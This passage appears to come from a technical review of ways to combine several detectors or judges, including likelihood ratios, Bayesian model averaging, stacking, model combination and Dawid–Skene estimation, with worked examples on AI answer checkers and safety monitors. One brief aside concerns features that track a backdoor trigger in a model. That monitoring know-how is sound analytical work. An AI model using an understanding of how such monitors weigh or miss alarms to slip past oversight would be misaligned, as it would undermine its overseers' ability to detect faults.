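With four equal detectors, the ranking simply follows the number of alarms. It is more useful when the detectors differ. Two yes-or-no tests can combine in 16 ways, three in 256 and four in 65,536. Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 rules for three COVID-19 antigen tests and found only four efficient ones, apart from flagging everyone or no one. Assuming independence, likelihood ratios lead to four rules without a search:

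| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens test positive | 68.7% | 0% |
| Siemens positive, or both Abbott and Innova positive | 84.6% | 0.003% |
| Siemens or Abbott positive | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Any test positive | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The second rule adds 16 percentage points of recall with almost no additional false positives, because agreement between two less specific tests is nearly as strong evidence as a positive result from one very specific test. However, the Siemens test's false-positive rate of 0% is only an estimate. Its 95% interval extends to 2%, and a rate that high would make it the least specific of the three.

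Grasso, Liguori and colleagues used a rule of the same form to find vulnerable functions in C and C++ programs (*Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, 2026). They trained one detector on the source code, one on its syntax tree and one on a graph of its possible execution paths. The rule flags a function if the source-code detector fires or if both of the others do. They report an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for a majority vote and 0.73 for the source-code detector alone.

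The reported gain is hard to accept. On a balanced test set, the reported precision and recall correspond to false alarms on about 29% of safe functions for the source-code detector and about 24% for the combined rule. But the combined rule raises an alarm whenever the source-code detector does, so it can't raise fewer false alarms on the same records.

### Theoria and two holistic judges

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) describe a system of the same name that they built to check AI-written answers. It rewrites each answer as a series of small steps, has language models check every step, and certifies the answer only if all the steps pass. The researchers compared it on 185 expert-level problems with two holistic judges, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex, which each gave the whole answer a confidence score. Theoria certified 105 answers, so each judge certified its 105 highest-scoring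 answers to match.

In the terms used so far, a correct answer is a positive and a certification is an alarm. Coverage is the share of all problems whose answers a rule certifies.

| Rule | Certified | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 91.4% | 56.8% |
| Opus | 105 | 97 | 92.4% | 56.8% |
| Codex | 105 | 98 | 93.3% | 56.8% |
| All three | 67 | 65 | 97.0% | 36.2% |
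| At least two | 109 | 102 | 93.6% | 58.9% |
| Any | 140 | 125 | 89.3% | 75.7% |

The majority vote certified four more correct answers than Codex alone and the same number of wrong ones, seven. Saldivar and Slivinski worked out the combinations afterwards from existing results, and a difference of four could easily be chance. The union certified 27 more correct answers than Codex but more than twice as many wrong ones. The AI that wrote the answers was right on 155 of the 185 problems, so even certifying every answer would have given a precision of 83.8%.

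Saldivar and Slivinski call the methods complementary because the Jaccard index of their errors was only 0.14 to 0.36. An error here is a wrong answer that a method certified, so the index measures overlap in false alarms, not in correct certifications. The index is also no lower than chance would predict. With about 30 wrong answers in total, if the errors were independent, the index would be about 0.15 for Theoria and Opus, where it was 0.14, and about 0.14 for the other two pairs, where it was 0.36. They claim that no wrong answer gets past both methods in a pair, but they also list two that all three methods certified.

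The results also suggest that multiplying likelihood ratios overstates the evidence when detectors overlap. Based on the 155 correct and 30 wrong answers, a certification has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 for Theoria, 2.3 for Opus and 2.7 for Codex. If the three were independent, answers certified by all of them would include 68 correct ones for every wrong one. The actual figure was 32.5, though it depends on only two errors. The evidence is clearer for the 45 answers that no method certified. Independence predicts that 41% of them would be correct, but 30 (67%) were.

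### An SAE feature and a hand-written rule

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) combined SAE features with a hand-written rule. The work used GPT-2, a small language model, on a naming task rather than a safety problem. For example, the next word after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Each feature responded to one name as the expected answer. The rule identified the repeated name and chose the other one.

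Munigety tested five features on the original kind of prompt, on prompts with new places and objects, and on prompts with a different sentence structure. The features and the rule had 100% recall on all three.

| Detector | False-positive rate, original prompts | New words | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Hand-written rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both fire (AND) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
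| Either fires (OR) | 1% | 3% | 4% |

In Munigety's test, AND only equalled the hand-written rule, which made no errors, so it wasn't strictly better than either detector alone, although the paper describes it that way. OR couldn't improve recall because there were no missed cases to recover. The test therefore shows that AND can remove a feature's false alarms, but not whether combining features helps when each misses most cases.

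A second analysis gave the hand-written rule a 5% failure rate, to imitate messier real text. Munigety assumed that 2% of an AI system's draft replies to customers contain a name error, that a missed error costs $50 and that reviewing a false alarm costs $0.42. The feature alone, with a higher threshold, had 99% recall and almost no false alarms. It was the cheapest option, at $8.96 per 1,000 drafts, compared with $1,000 for no monitoring.

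Requiring both alarms (AND) limited recall to at most 94%, because the rule missed some errors that the feature caught. Missing 6% of the 20 errors in 1,000 drafts would cost $60. Accepting either alarm (OR) added the rule's false alarms, and a 5% false-positive rate on the 980 correct drafts would cost about $21. OR became the cheapest option when Munigety raised the share of drafts with errors to 20%, because there were more errors to catch and fewer correct drafts to review by mistake.

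## Bayesian model averaging over single detectors

When an operator doesn't know which of several detectors to trust, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) keeps them all and averages their predictions. The usual practice is to test the detectors, pick the best and treat it as correct from then on. In the tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) argue that this ignores the chance of having picked the wrong model, and so leads to overconfident conclusions.

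### Definition

BMA starts from a list of models and a prior for each, which is the probability that it is the true model before anyone looks at the data. Each model also has a marginal likelihood, the probability it gave to the data, averaged over its unknown parameters. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, set out the two formulas, for which they cite Hoeting and colleagues:

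weight of model k = (prior of k × marginal likelihood of k) / (sum of the same product over all models)

prediction = weight of model 1 × prediction of model 1 + weight of model 2 × prediction of model 2 + …

*Bayesian Ensembling*, by Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), describes an equivalent version of Bayesian model averaging that updates the weights after every labelled record. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the record's actual label, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two models have equal weights, and one gives a record a 90% chance of being positive while the other gives it 10%. If the record is positive, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1.

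### Turning a detector into a model

A detector fires or stays silent, so it doesn't yet predict anything. To make it a model, we give it two unknown rates: the share of positives among the records on which it fires (its precision) and the share among the records on which it is silent. Each rate gets a Beta prior, and with α = β = 1 the marginal likelihood has a simple form:

marginal likelihood = [hits! × false alarms! / (alarms + 1)!] × [misses! × correct silences! / (silences + 1)!]

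The exclamation mark stands for a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The whole algorithm is then:

1. Run every detector on the same set of labelled records.
2. Give each detector a prior weight, such as 1/4 for each of four.
3. Count each detector's hits, false alarms, misses and correct silences.
4. Estimate its two rates as (hits + 1) / (alarms + 2) and (misses + 1) / (silences + 2).
5. Compute its marginal likelihood and multiply it by the prior weight.
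6. Divide each product by the sum of all the products to get the final weights.
7. For a new record, take each detector's rate for what it did (fired or stayed silent), multiply by its weight, and add up the results.

Detector A, with 25 hits and one false alarm on 10,000 records, has rates of 26/28 = 92.9% and 76/9,976 = 0.76%. Its marginal likelihood is about 10⁻¹⁹⁷, so the calculation should use logarithms.

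Step 1 matters because a marginal likelihood is a product with one factor per record. A detector tested on only 300 records would have far fewer factors, and its marginal likelihood would be enormously larger for that reason alone. The rates also hold only at the labelled set's base rate. If that set had 100 positives and 100 negatives, A's rate when silent would be about 43%, which would be far too high for ordinary traffic.

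### The case for BMA

BMA explicitly represents uncertainty about which detector to trust. If the labelled data don't clearly favour one of two detectors, both keep substantial weight, and a record on which they disagree gets an intermediate probability. Because the output is a probability rather than a vote, an operator can use it to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss.

It also discounts detectors with little evidence behind them. A detector that has fired twice and been right both times has an observed precision of 100%, but the estimate in step 4 is only 75%. After 50 correct alarms out of 50, the estimate is 98.1%.

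Unlike multiplying likelihood ratios, BMA also handles copies of a detector safely, because the average of identical predictions is the same prediction.

If BMA starts with equal weights on K models and updates them record by record, the probability it gives to the whole sequence of labels is guaranteed to be at least 1/K of what the best single model gives. Waxman and colleagues express this as a total log loss that exceeds the best model's by at most log K. For four detectors, that is 1.39 nats (units of natural logarithm), however many records there are. But the guarantee is only relative to the best single detector, which is a low standard if each detector has 25% recall.

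Hoeting and colleagues report that BMA improved predictions on new data in their examples. In a comment published with their tutorial, David Draper found one of these gains unconvincing. In that example, each method sorted patients with a liver disease into risk groups. Of the patients BMA rated as high-risk, 81% died, compared with 75% for a standard method of selecting variables and 72% for the single most probable model. Each figure had a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points, and the three methods had similar death rates in the other risk groups.

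### Dilution by silent detectors

Suppose four detectors like A have equal weights, and one of them fires on a record while the other three are silent. At the observed rates, the detector that fired predicts 96.2% and each silent one predicts 0.75%. The average is

(96.2% + 0.75% + 0.75% + 0.75%) / 4 = 24.6%

With the Beta estimates it is 23.8%. But a record with one alarm has a 96.2% chance of being positive if the four detectors catch separate positives, and a 91.3% chance if they fire independently.

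| Detectors that fire | BMA with equal weights | Multiplied likelihood ratios (independent detectors) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 0.32% |
| One | 24.6% | 91.3% |
| Two | 48.5% | over 99.99% |
| Three | 72.3% | over 99.99% |
| Four | 96.2% | over 99.99% |

The average is too low because BMA gives each silent detector's 0.75% the same weight as the 96.2% from the detector that fired, although silence from a detector like A is only weak evidence. Adding detectors makes the problem worse, and with 13 equally weighted detectors, a single alarm gives an average of 8.1%.

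The average also can't exceed the most confident prediction in it. When all four detectors fire, BMA returns 96.2%, which is correct if the detectors are copies of one another but far too low if they are independent.

The harm this does depends on how the operator uses the probability. More alarms still mean a higher probability, so the ranking is preserved, and a threshold of 10% would flag every record with at least one alarm, as a union would. But an operator who acts only above 50% would ignore records with one or two alarms. The ensemble would then catch about 5 of the 100 positives if the detectors fire independently, and none if they catch separate positives, while A alone catches 25. The right threshold also changes whenever someone adds or removes a detector.

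An operator who checks only the overall total might not notice the error. If the four detectors catch different positives, 104 records have an alarm, and these include all 100 positives. BMA predicts the correct total, but it assigns only about 26 positives to those 104 records and about 74 to the 9,896 without an alarm, which contain none.

Even so, the diluted average gives the actual labels a much higher probability than a single detector does. In the same example, the log-likelihood is −446 for A alone, −216 for the equally weighted average and −17 for a rule that assigns a probability of 96.2% to any record with an alarm and 0% to the rest. Equal weights would therefore be tolerable, but BMA keeps them only if the detectors tie exactly.

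### The collapse of the weights

Suppose detector B catches 20 positives, none of which A catches, and raises one false alarm on a record that A does not flag. Over 10,000 records, the best-fitting rates give a log-likelihood of −445.7 for A and −469.8 for B. The difference is 24.1 nats, so the labels are about 28 billion times as probable under A's model as under B's. With the Beta priors, the difference is 23.8 nats, or about 23 billion to one. If the two models have equal prior probabilities, BMA gives A practically all the weight.

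A record on which only B fires then gets a probability of 0.76%, the positive rate among records on which A does not fire. A record with no alarm gets the same probability to about eight decimal places. Yet 20 of the 21 records in the data on which only B fires (95%) are positives. At any sensible threshold, the ensemble catches the same 25 positives as A, while flagging a record when either detector fires would catch 45, with one more false alarm.

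Only five records produce this gap. Each positive that A catches and B misses has a probability of about 93% under A's model and about 0.8% under B's, so it multiplies the odds in A's favour by roughly 120, or 4.8 nats. Each positive that only B catches does the reverse. A alone catches 25 positives and B alone catches 20, so 20 on each side cancel and the remaining five give A a lead of about 24 nats.

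More data make the collapse worse. The table keeps both detectors' counts in the same proportions and uses the fitted rates.

| Labelled records | Positives | A's lead in nats | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.4 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 12.0 | 0.0006% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 24.1 | about 1 in 28 billion |

Different priors on the rates hardly matter here. If we expected alarms to be right 90% of the time and 1% of silent records to be positive, using Beta(9, 1) and Beta(1, 99) priors, the lead would be 24.0 nats instead of 23.8. Only prior odds of billions to one in favour of B could keep the two level.

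BMA can put nearly all the weight on one detector even when the detectors have performed almost equally well. Suppose one of the four detectors catches 25 positives and the others catch 24 each, with one false alarm apiece. The first detector gets 97.6% of the weight and the others get 0.8% each. If only one of those others fires on a record, BMA gives the record a probability of about 1.5% of being positive, compared with 24% when all four detectors are tied.

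A difference of one hit is usually due to luck. If two detectors each have a true recall of 25% and fire independently, their hit counts on 100 positives will be equal about 1 time in 15. In every other case, assuming one false alarm each, BMA puts over 99% of the weight on whichever detector happened to get more hits. A second test set might favour the other one just as strongly. Reichelt and colleagues describe this instability more generally, citing earlier work in which the choice of model that received nearly all the weight could change drastically with a fresh sample of data. In some of their experiments, equal weights predicted better than BMA's.

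B can recover by the same arithmetic. Five more positives that only B catches would give the two detectors equal weight, and a sixth would give B about 99% of the weight. So if attackers moved to a technique that only B detects, BMA could eventually switch from A to B, provided someone found and labelled those cases. It would then give little weight to the positives that only A catches.

Rounding can also prevent recovery. In *Dynamic Online Ensembles of Basis Expansions*, Waxman and Djurić (2024) point out that once a weight is rounded to exactly zero, it stays there because every later update multiplies it. In their experiments, which predicted quantities such as the forces in a robot arm, the weights often collapsed within a few thousand samples, which could happen before the data showed that another kind of model was needed. For A and B, a weight stored as an ordinary 64-bit number would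 reach zero after about 310,000 records. Storing the weight's logarithm instead avoids the problem.

The marginal likelihood also doesn't reward precision in the way a monitor needs. Suppose detector F catches 30 positives and raises 6 false alarms, for a precision of 83%. BMA would favour F over A by about 480,000 to one, because each additional hit raises the marginal likelihood far more than an additional false alarm lowers it. A might well be the better choice for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms.

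### One true model for all records

These results follow because each weight is the probability that one particular model generated all the labels. If one of the four tied detectors in the example did so, there is a 25% chance that it is the detector that fired, in which case the record is probably positive, and a 75% chance that it is one of the silent detectors. The correct answer is then 24.6%.

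For detectors, the assumption means that once we know whether the true detector fired, the other detectors' outputs give no further information about whether a record is positive. If A's model is true, every record on which A doesn't fire has the same 0.75% chance of being positive, whether or not B fires. The data rule this out, because under A's model the chance that at least 20 of B's 21 alarms are positives is about 1 in 10⁴¹. BMA only compares the listed models, so it doesn't include this check. B's model fits the labels even worse than A's, so A's gets the weight. A rule that fires if either detector fires would fit far better, but it isn't one of the listed models.

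Minka (2002) argues in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that BMA is a soft form of model selection. It spreads weight across several models only while there are too few data to tell them apart, and with enough data it settles on one.

Minka's example uses three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each of the three models predicts "o" for the points inside a different circle, so an equal vote among them is always right. But the circles are not placed quite symmetrically, so one model has a slightly lower error rate than the others. As the training set grows, BMA shifts weight towards that model, and its accuracy on test data falls. According to Minka, even error rates of 20% and 19.99% are different enough for BMA to put all its weight on the better model eventually.

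Minka was responding to experiments by Pedro Domingos. In *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, Domingos (1997) had written that BMA could be seen as the optimal approach to any task of learning from data. That paper tested BMA on several uses, including combining rules that apply to the same case, which closely resembles combining alarms. In *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, Domingos (2000) then found that BMA had consistently higher error rates than two simpler methods: bagging, which trains models on random resamples of the data and combines their votes, and partitioning, which trains them on separate parts of the data. Domingos blamed overfitting, meaning that BMA gave too much weight to models that fitted the training data well by chance.

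Minka replied that the results were unsurprising, since BMA was never a method for combining models, and suggested that a violated assumption might account for all of them. With more data, overfitting should fade, but the collapse onto a single model that Minka describes becomes complete. Detectors can have both problems. With 100 positives, chance may determine which of two equally good detectors gets the weight, and even with a million, BMA would still select only one of two complementary detectors.

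The defence of BMA is that it is optimal when one of the candidate models is true, and Minka accepts this. Waxman and colleagues tested BMA with and without a true model, using artificial data in which 15 variables each had a weak effect on the outcome. In the first test, each of 15 models used a single variable, so none of them was true. BMA put nearly all its weight on one model and predicted far worse than methods that chose the weights by how well the mixture predicted. In the second test, the models used the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15, so the last model was true. BMA did best there, though the other methods came close. An ensemble of low-recall detectors is much more like the first test, since each detector covers only part of the target.

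The assumption that one candidate is correct is more plausible when the candidates are versions of the same detector. For example, an operator might have several features that all seemed to track the same backdoor trigger in a small test, and suspect that only one really does and the others looked good by chance. BMA would then be a reasonable way to use the features until there is enough data to identify the right one, and the operator would want BMA's weight to collapse onto that feature.

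### Low overlap and the argument for BMA

BMA weights don't depend on how much detectors overlap, because the marginal likelihood uses only a detector's own four counts. Low overlap between precise detectors is therefore not a reason to use BMA, even though it means each one has something to contribute. B's 20 hits are separate from A's 25, so ignoring B loses 20 positives. If all of B's hits were among A's, ignoring B would lose nothing, but B would have the same counts and get the same tiny weight.

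Low overlap between precise detectors is evidence against BMA's assumption that a single detector accounts for the labels. If A's model were true, B's alarms would be 96.2% precise where A also fires and 0.75% precise where A is silent. For B to reach its overall precision of 95%, about 99% of its alarms would have to be on records that A also flags.

The choice of detector matters more when overlap is low, because the detectors then disagree on nearly every record that either one flags. If they always fired together, their weights would make no difference. When both are precise, the operator doesn't need to choose between them, and low overlap is a reason to use a rule that uses both alarms. The disagreement would be a good reason to average if exactly one detector were the true model and the operator did not yet know which.

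## Averaging over combinations and learning the weights

BMA can assign weight only to the models on its list. When the list held only detector A, which catches 25 positives, and detector B, which catches 20 others, BMA put nearly all the weight on A. Adding the rule "either detector fires" to the list gives a very different result.

### Adding a combination to the list

| Model | Hits | False alarms | Log-likelihood (nats) |
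|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 25 | 1 | −445.7 |
| B fires | 20 | 1 | −469.8 |
| Either fires | 45 | 2 | −349.0 |

The new model's log-likelihood is about 97 nats higher than that of A's model, and nearly all of the difference comes from the 20 positives that only B catches. A's model gives each of these a 0.75% probability of being positive, while the new model gives each 95.7%, a gain of 4.8 nats per record. With the same Beta priors as before, the difference is 96 nats, or about 10⁴² to one in favor of the new model. If only B fires on a record, BMA now gives it a 93.9% chance of being positive, up from 0.76%.

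The weights now also depend on overlap. If all 20 of B's hits were among A's 25, the combined rule would add a false alarm but no hits, and BMA would favour A alone by about 14 to 1.

We could also include a model with a separate rate for each pattern of alarms (A only, B only, both or neither). It fits the data 0.01 nats better than "either fires", but BMA gives the simpler rule about six times the weight because the marginal likelihood penalises the extra rate. The two models make similar predictions when only one detector fires. When both fire, "either fires" predicts 93.9%, while the pattern model predicts only 50%, its prior mean, because the data contain no record of both firing. BMA predicts 88%, which is a reasonable compromise when the data can't show which prediction is better.

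Minka recommends the same remedy, which is to use BMA to infer which linear combination of models produced the data, rather than which single model did. In the example with three circles, BMA would then converge on the equal vote, which is always right.

### Logistic regression on subsets of detectors

With many detectors, we need a systematic way to list combinations. Logistic regression gives each detector in a subset a weight and adds up the weights of those that fire:

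log odds of a positive = constant + weight of A × (1 if A fires, else 0) + weight of B × (1 if B fires, else 0) + …

BMA fits one regression per subset of detectors and averages their predictions. For A and B together, the best fit has a constant of −5.2 and weights of 8.4 and 8.2. This fit reproduces the observed precision of each detector, so its log-likelihood is also −349.0.

This is the same sum as in the Chair–Varshney rule, except that the regression fits all the weights together, so two copies of a detector share one weight instead of counting twice. But if both A and B fire, the regression predicts 99.999%, even though no record in the data has two alarms.

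*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) works out when such a sum is correct. Its model allows each pair of judges (detectors, in our case) to influence one another. If these influences are the same among positives and negatives, a weighted sum still gives the right log odds, although the dependence changes the constant and makes the weights harder to estimate. If they differ, the formula needs an extra term for each pair that fires together. Twenty detectors have 190 pairs, so estimating these terms takes far more data.

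With k detectors there are 2^k subsets, which is 16 for four detectors, 1,024 for ten and about a million for 20. Giving every subset an equal prior favors subsets containing about half the detectors. With 20 detectors, subsets with 8 to 12 members get 74% of the prior, while those with three or fewer get 0.13%. An operator who expects only a few detectors to be useful could instead give each one a 10% chance of inclusion, for an expected total of two.

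Near-copies also distort the prior. If a list contains one version of A, half of the subsets include it, but with three versions, seven-eighths include at least one. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) describes a remedy called dilution priors, which give less weight to models that closely resemble others on the list.

The prior on the weights also affects which subsets get the most probability. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give an example in which a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 already covers all plausible values. Widening it to 100 hardly changes the model's predictions but divides its probability by about 10. In BMA over subsets, this division applies once for each detector in the subset, so a very vague prior favours small subsets regardless of the data.

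A prior that is too wide also causes trouble for a detector without false alarms. Suppose all 25 of A's alarms were correct. The regression would then fit better the larger A's weight became, so the best-fitting weight would be infinite and the predicted precision 100%. Regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero, keeps the weight finite. But with so few alarms, the answer depends heavily on how strong the pull is:

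| Standard deviation of a normal prior centred on zero | Predicted precision at the most probable weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 2.5 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

The Beta estimate for the same detector is 26/27, or 96.3%, which suggests a standard deviation of slightly over 2.5.

Yao advises against averaging long lists of weak models, such as regressions on subsets, and prefers one larger model that contains them all as special cases. For detectors, the larger model is a single regularised regression on all of them, with one weight per detector. Regularisation shrinks a useless detector's weight towards zero.

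If the labelled data contain more positives than ordinary traffic, the constant needs correcting:

corrected constant = fitted constant + log(odds in traffic / odds in the labelled data)

For a regression fitted to equal numbers of positives and negatives, a base rate of 1% means subtracting 4.6.

### Bayesian model combination

Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, put Minka's suggestion into practice. Their method, Bayesian model combination (BMC), applies BMA to weighted averages of the models:

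prediction = sum over combinations of (probability of the combination given the data × prediction of the combination)

They trained ten decision trees and gave each a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3. This produced 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, whose weights they rescaled to add up to 1. They scored each combination by its accuracy on the training data, using

likelihood = (1 − error rate)^(correct answers) × (error rate)^(wrong answers)

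A second version started from random weights and gradually concentrated its search around the best combinations it had found.

| Method | Average accuracy on 50 datasets |
|---|---|
| BMA | 81.64% |
| Single tree | 82.37% |
| Bagging | 82.79% |
| Boosting (later trees focus on earlier errors) | 83.62% |
| BMC, fixed grid of weights | 83.93% |
| BMC, random search | 84.02% |

Both versions of BMC did significantly better than BMA and the single tree, but neither was significantly better than boosting. A quarter of the gap between BMA and the first version of BMC came from a single dataset on yeast proteins, where BMA scored 31.2% and BMC scored 60.2%.

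BMC needs the same labels as BMA but much more computation, since a grid for 20 detectors would have 3.5 billion combinations. Its averaging of probabilities is a worse problem for low-recall detectors. When only A fires, the average exceeds 50% only if A has at least 52% of the weight, and B needs the same weight when only B fires. They can't both have it, so no weighted average can classify both detectors' separate hits as positives at a 50% threshold. Monteith and colleagues suggest non-linear combinations as future work, and an ensemble of low-recall detectors would need them.

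### Stacking

Stacking abandons the question of which model is true and chooses the weights that make the combination predict best. Yao and colleagues trace the idea to David Wolpert's work in 1992 and extend it from single-number predictions to probabilities. Their method maximises

average over records of log(weight of model 1 × probability from model 1 + weight of model 2 × probability from model 2 + …)

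Each probability is what the model assigns to the record's true label when fitted to all the other records. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1.

Leaving out each record in turn matters most for trained detectors such as probes. A probe that has memorised its training records scores perfectly on them, so stacking would give it too much weight if it used those results.

With enough data, stacking converges to the weighted average closest to the truth, not to a single model as BMA does. With the fitted rates, stacking gives A 56% of the weight and B 44%. The log-likelihood is −378, much better than the −446 for A alone but well short of the −349 for "either fires". A record gets a 54% chance of being positive if only A fires and 42% if only B does. Stacking keeps weight on both detectors, but when only one fires, the other still lowers the averaged probability.

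The dilution goes away if the second stage is a logistic regression on the detectors' outputs instead of a weighted average. This is still stacking, as long as the outputs come from records the detectors did not train on.

Stacking does not need a prior on the models, and adding a copy of a model does not change the best achievable prediction. Yao also warns against dropping models with small weights, because a model that is poor overall may be the best one for a few records. A low-recall detector fits this description well. But a small weight is difficult to estimate from a few positives, and leave-one-out scores are also noisy in small samples.

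An operator who receives labels gradually can update the weights after each one. Waxman and colleagues describe one such rule, Soft-Bayes:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η + η × model's probability for the label / ensemble's probability for the label)

With η = 1 this is ordinary BMA, which moved two equal weights to 0.9 and 0.1 after one record in the earlier example. With η = 0.1 the same record moves them only to 0.54 and 0.46.

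Spreading weight across models doesn't necessarily improve predictions. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, tested stacking on lists of models that probably didn't include the true one. They asked a language model to write 250 statistical programs for each of three tasks, then used the valid ones to predict US counties' annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing.

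| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Test log score, BMA | Test log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA put nearly all its weight on one program in every task and stacking did not, yet their predictions were about equally good. For floods, the scores agree to three decimal places even though stacking moved 41% of the weight to a second program. The two programs probably made almost the same predictions, in which case the weights hardly mattered. Ten test counties per task are also too few to detect a modest difference, and stacking was penalized for moving away from BMA's weights. Stacking could help more with complementary detectors, because their predictions differ on the cases that matter.

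### Weights that depend on the record

If detector A detects fraud in English and detector B detects fraud in Spanish, the best weights depend on the record's language. Hierarchical stacking, which Yao reviews, learns separate weights for each group of records. Weights learned from a small group alone would be unreliable, so a prior pulls each group's weights towards the overall average.

Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei (2025), in *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging*, instead let the weights vary with every record:

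prediction = sum over models of (probability that the model is the right one for this record × prediction of the model)

A small neural network learns these probabilities from labelled data. It is trained to give more weight to models that predicted each label well, with a penalty for departing from a prior that also depends on the record. In principle this could prevent dilution, because the network could give all the weight to whichever detector fired.

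The method has a guarantee for the ideal weights, which the network only approximates. Compared with any rule that picks one model per record, the average loss in log score is at most the average of −log(weight on the model the rule picks). If that weight is always 1/4, the bound is 1.39 nats per record. BMA's bound was 1.39 nats in total across all records, but only relative to the best single model.

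The prior may be a poor fit for rare positives. For yes-or-no labels, it scores each model by log(p) + log(1 − p), summed over the training records and the new one, where p is the predicted chance of a positive. This favours predictions closer to 50%. For a silent record, B predicts 0.80% and A predicts 0.75%. This small difference adds up over thousands of silent records, so the formula, taken literally, would favour B by about 630 nats on the 10,000 records, far more than the 24 nats by which the labels favour A.

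Slavutsky and colleagues compared their method with eight others, including BMA and a mixture of experts, which also varies its weights but trains them only to fit the labels. In a test on credit-card fraud, they report the best accuracy and the lowest calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies). However, they did not measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which matters more for rare fraud. They also balanced the classes in the training data but not in the test data. On two standard classification datasets, the advantage was small:

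| Method | Credit risk: accuracy | Credit risk: calibration error | Spam: accuracy | Spam: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-adaptive BMA | 68.4% | 0.175 | 76.4% | 0.146 |
| BMA | 64.8% | 0.174 | 76.0% | 0.169 |
| Equal weights | 67.6% | 0.172 | 70.2% | 0.163 |
| Mixture of experts | 62.4% | 0.296 | 76.0% | 0.095 |

The new method had the highest accuracy of the nine methods on both datasets, but its lead over the runner-up was under half a percentage point, and its results varied by 3 to 5 points between runs. At least one other method had lower calibration error on each dataset. On the fraud data, the new method took 461 seconds, compared with 17 for hierarchical stacking.

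### Estimating error rates without labels

All these methods need labelled positives, which are often scarce. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of several observers without knowing any of the right answers. For detectors, the model is

probability of a label and a set of outputs = share of records with that label × probability of detector 1's output given the label × probability of detector 2's output given the label × …

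The algorithm alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the rates:

1. Give each record a rough probability of being positive, for example a high one if any detector fires.
2. Estimate the base rate and each detector's recall and false-positive rate, counting a record with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a positive and 0.3 of a negative.
3. Use these rates to recompute every record's probability by multiplying likelihood ratios.
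4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method needs at least three detectors. With two detectors, there are five unknown rates (the base rate, two recalls and two false-positive rates), but the four possible patterns of alarms give only three independent frequencies. With three detectors, there are seven unknown rates and seven independent frequencies.

The algorithm also doesn't identify which of its two groups is unsafe. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to AI judges, uses agreement with the majority vote to decide. For detectors that rarely fire, it is simpler to treat the group with more alarms as unsafe.

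Without labels, the method learns only from agreement between detectors, so it fails on perfectly complementary ones. Suppose three detectors each fire on 26 of 10,000 records and never on the same one. Three detectors firing at random at the same rate would produce nearly the same pattern, since each pair would share only 0.07 alarms on average. The data therefore provide almost no evidence that any alarm is correct.

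A few labels help with both problems. In *Bayesian Classifier Combination*, Ghahramani and Kim (2003) treat labelled records as known answers inside the same model and put priors on the error rates. This version, independent Bayesian classifier combination, doesn't assume that any one classifier is the true model. In six tests with 500 to 1,000 labelled records each, it made fewer errors than a majority vote in four, tied in the fifth and did very slightly worse in the sixth. The biggest improvement reduced the error rate from 14.6% to 12.4%. A variant that used no labels did less well in initial trials.

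Priors are especially useful for precise detectors because an operator can start from the Beta distributions of an earlier test. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) likewise uses prior knowledge of the classifiers' abilities when training data are sparse, and its method of calculation is faster.

### When the detectors make the same mistakes

The basic Dawid–Skene model assumes conditional independence, and AI judges often violate it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and concluded that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula gives the same answer:

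effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

When judges share mistakes, Dawid–Skene can treat those mistakes as evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), its accuracy on a test of logical inference was 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On the most favourable of the other three datasets, its accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 88.7% for the vote.

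Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which every judge fires on half of the positives and half of the negatives, so no judge is informative alone. However, the judges mostly agree on positives, whether or not they fire, and don't on negatives. A rule that measures agreement becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows, while a rule that assumes independence does no better than chance. They prove a similar result for judges that are each better than chance.

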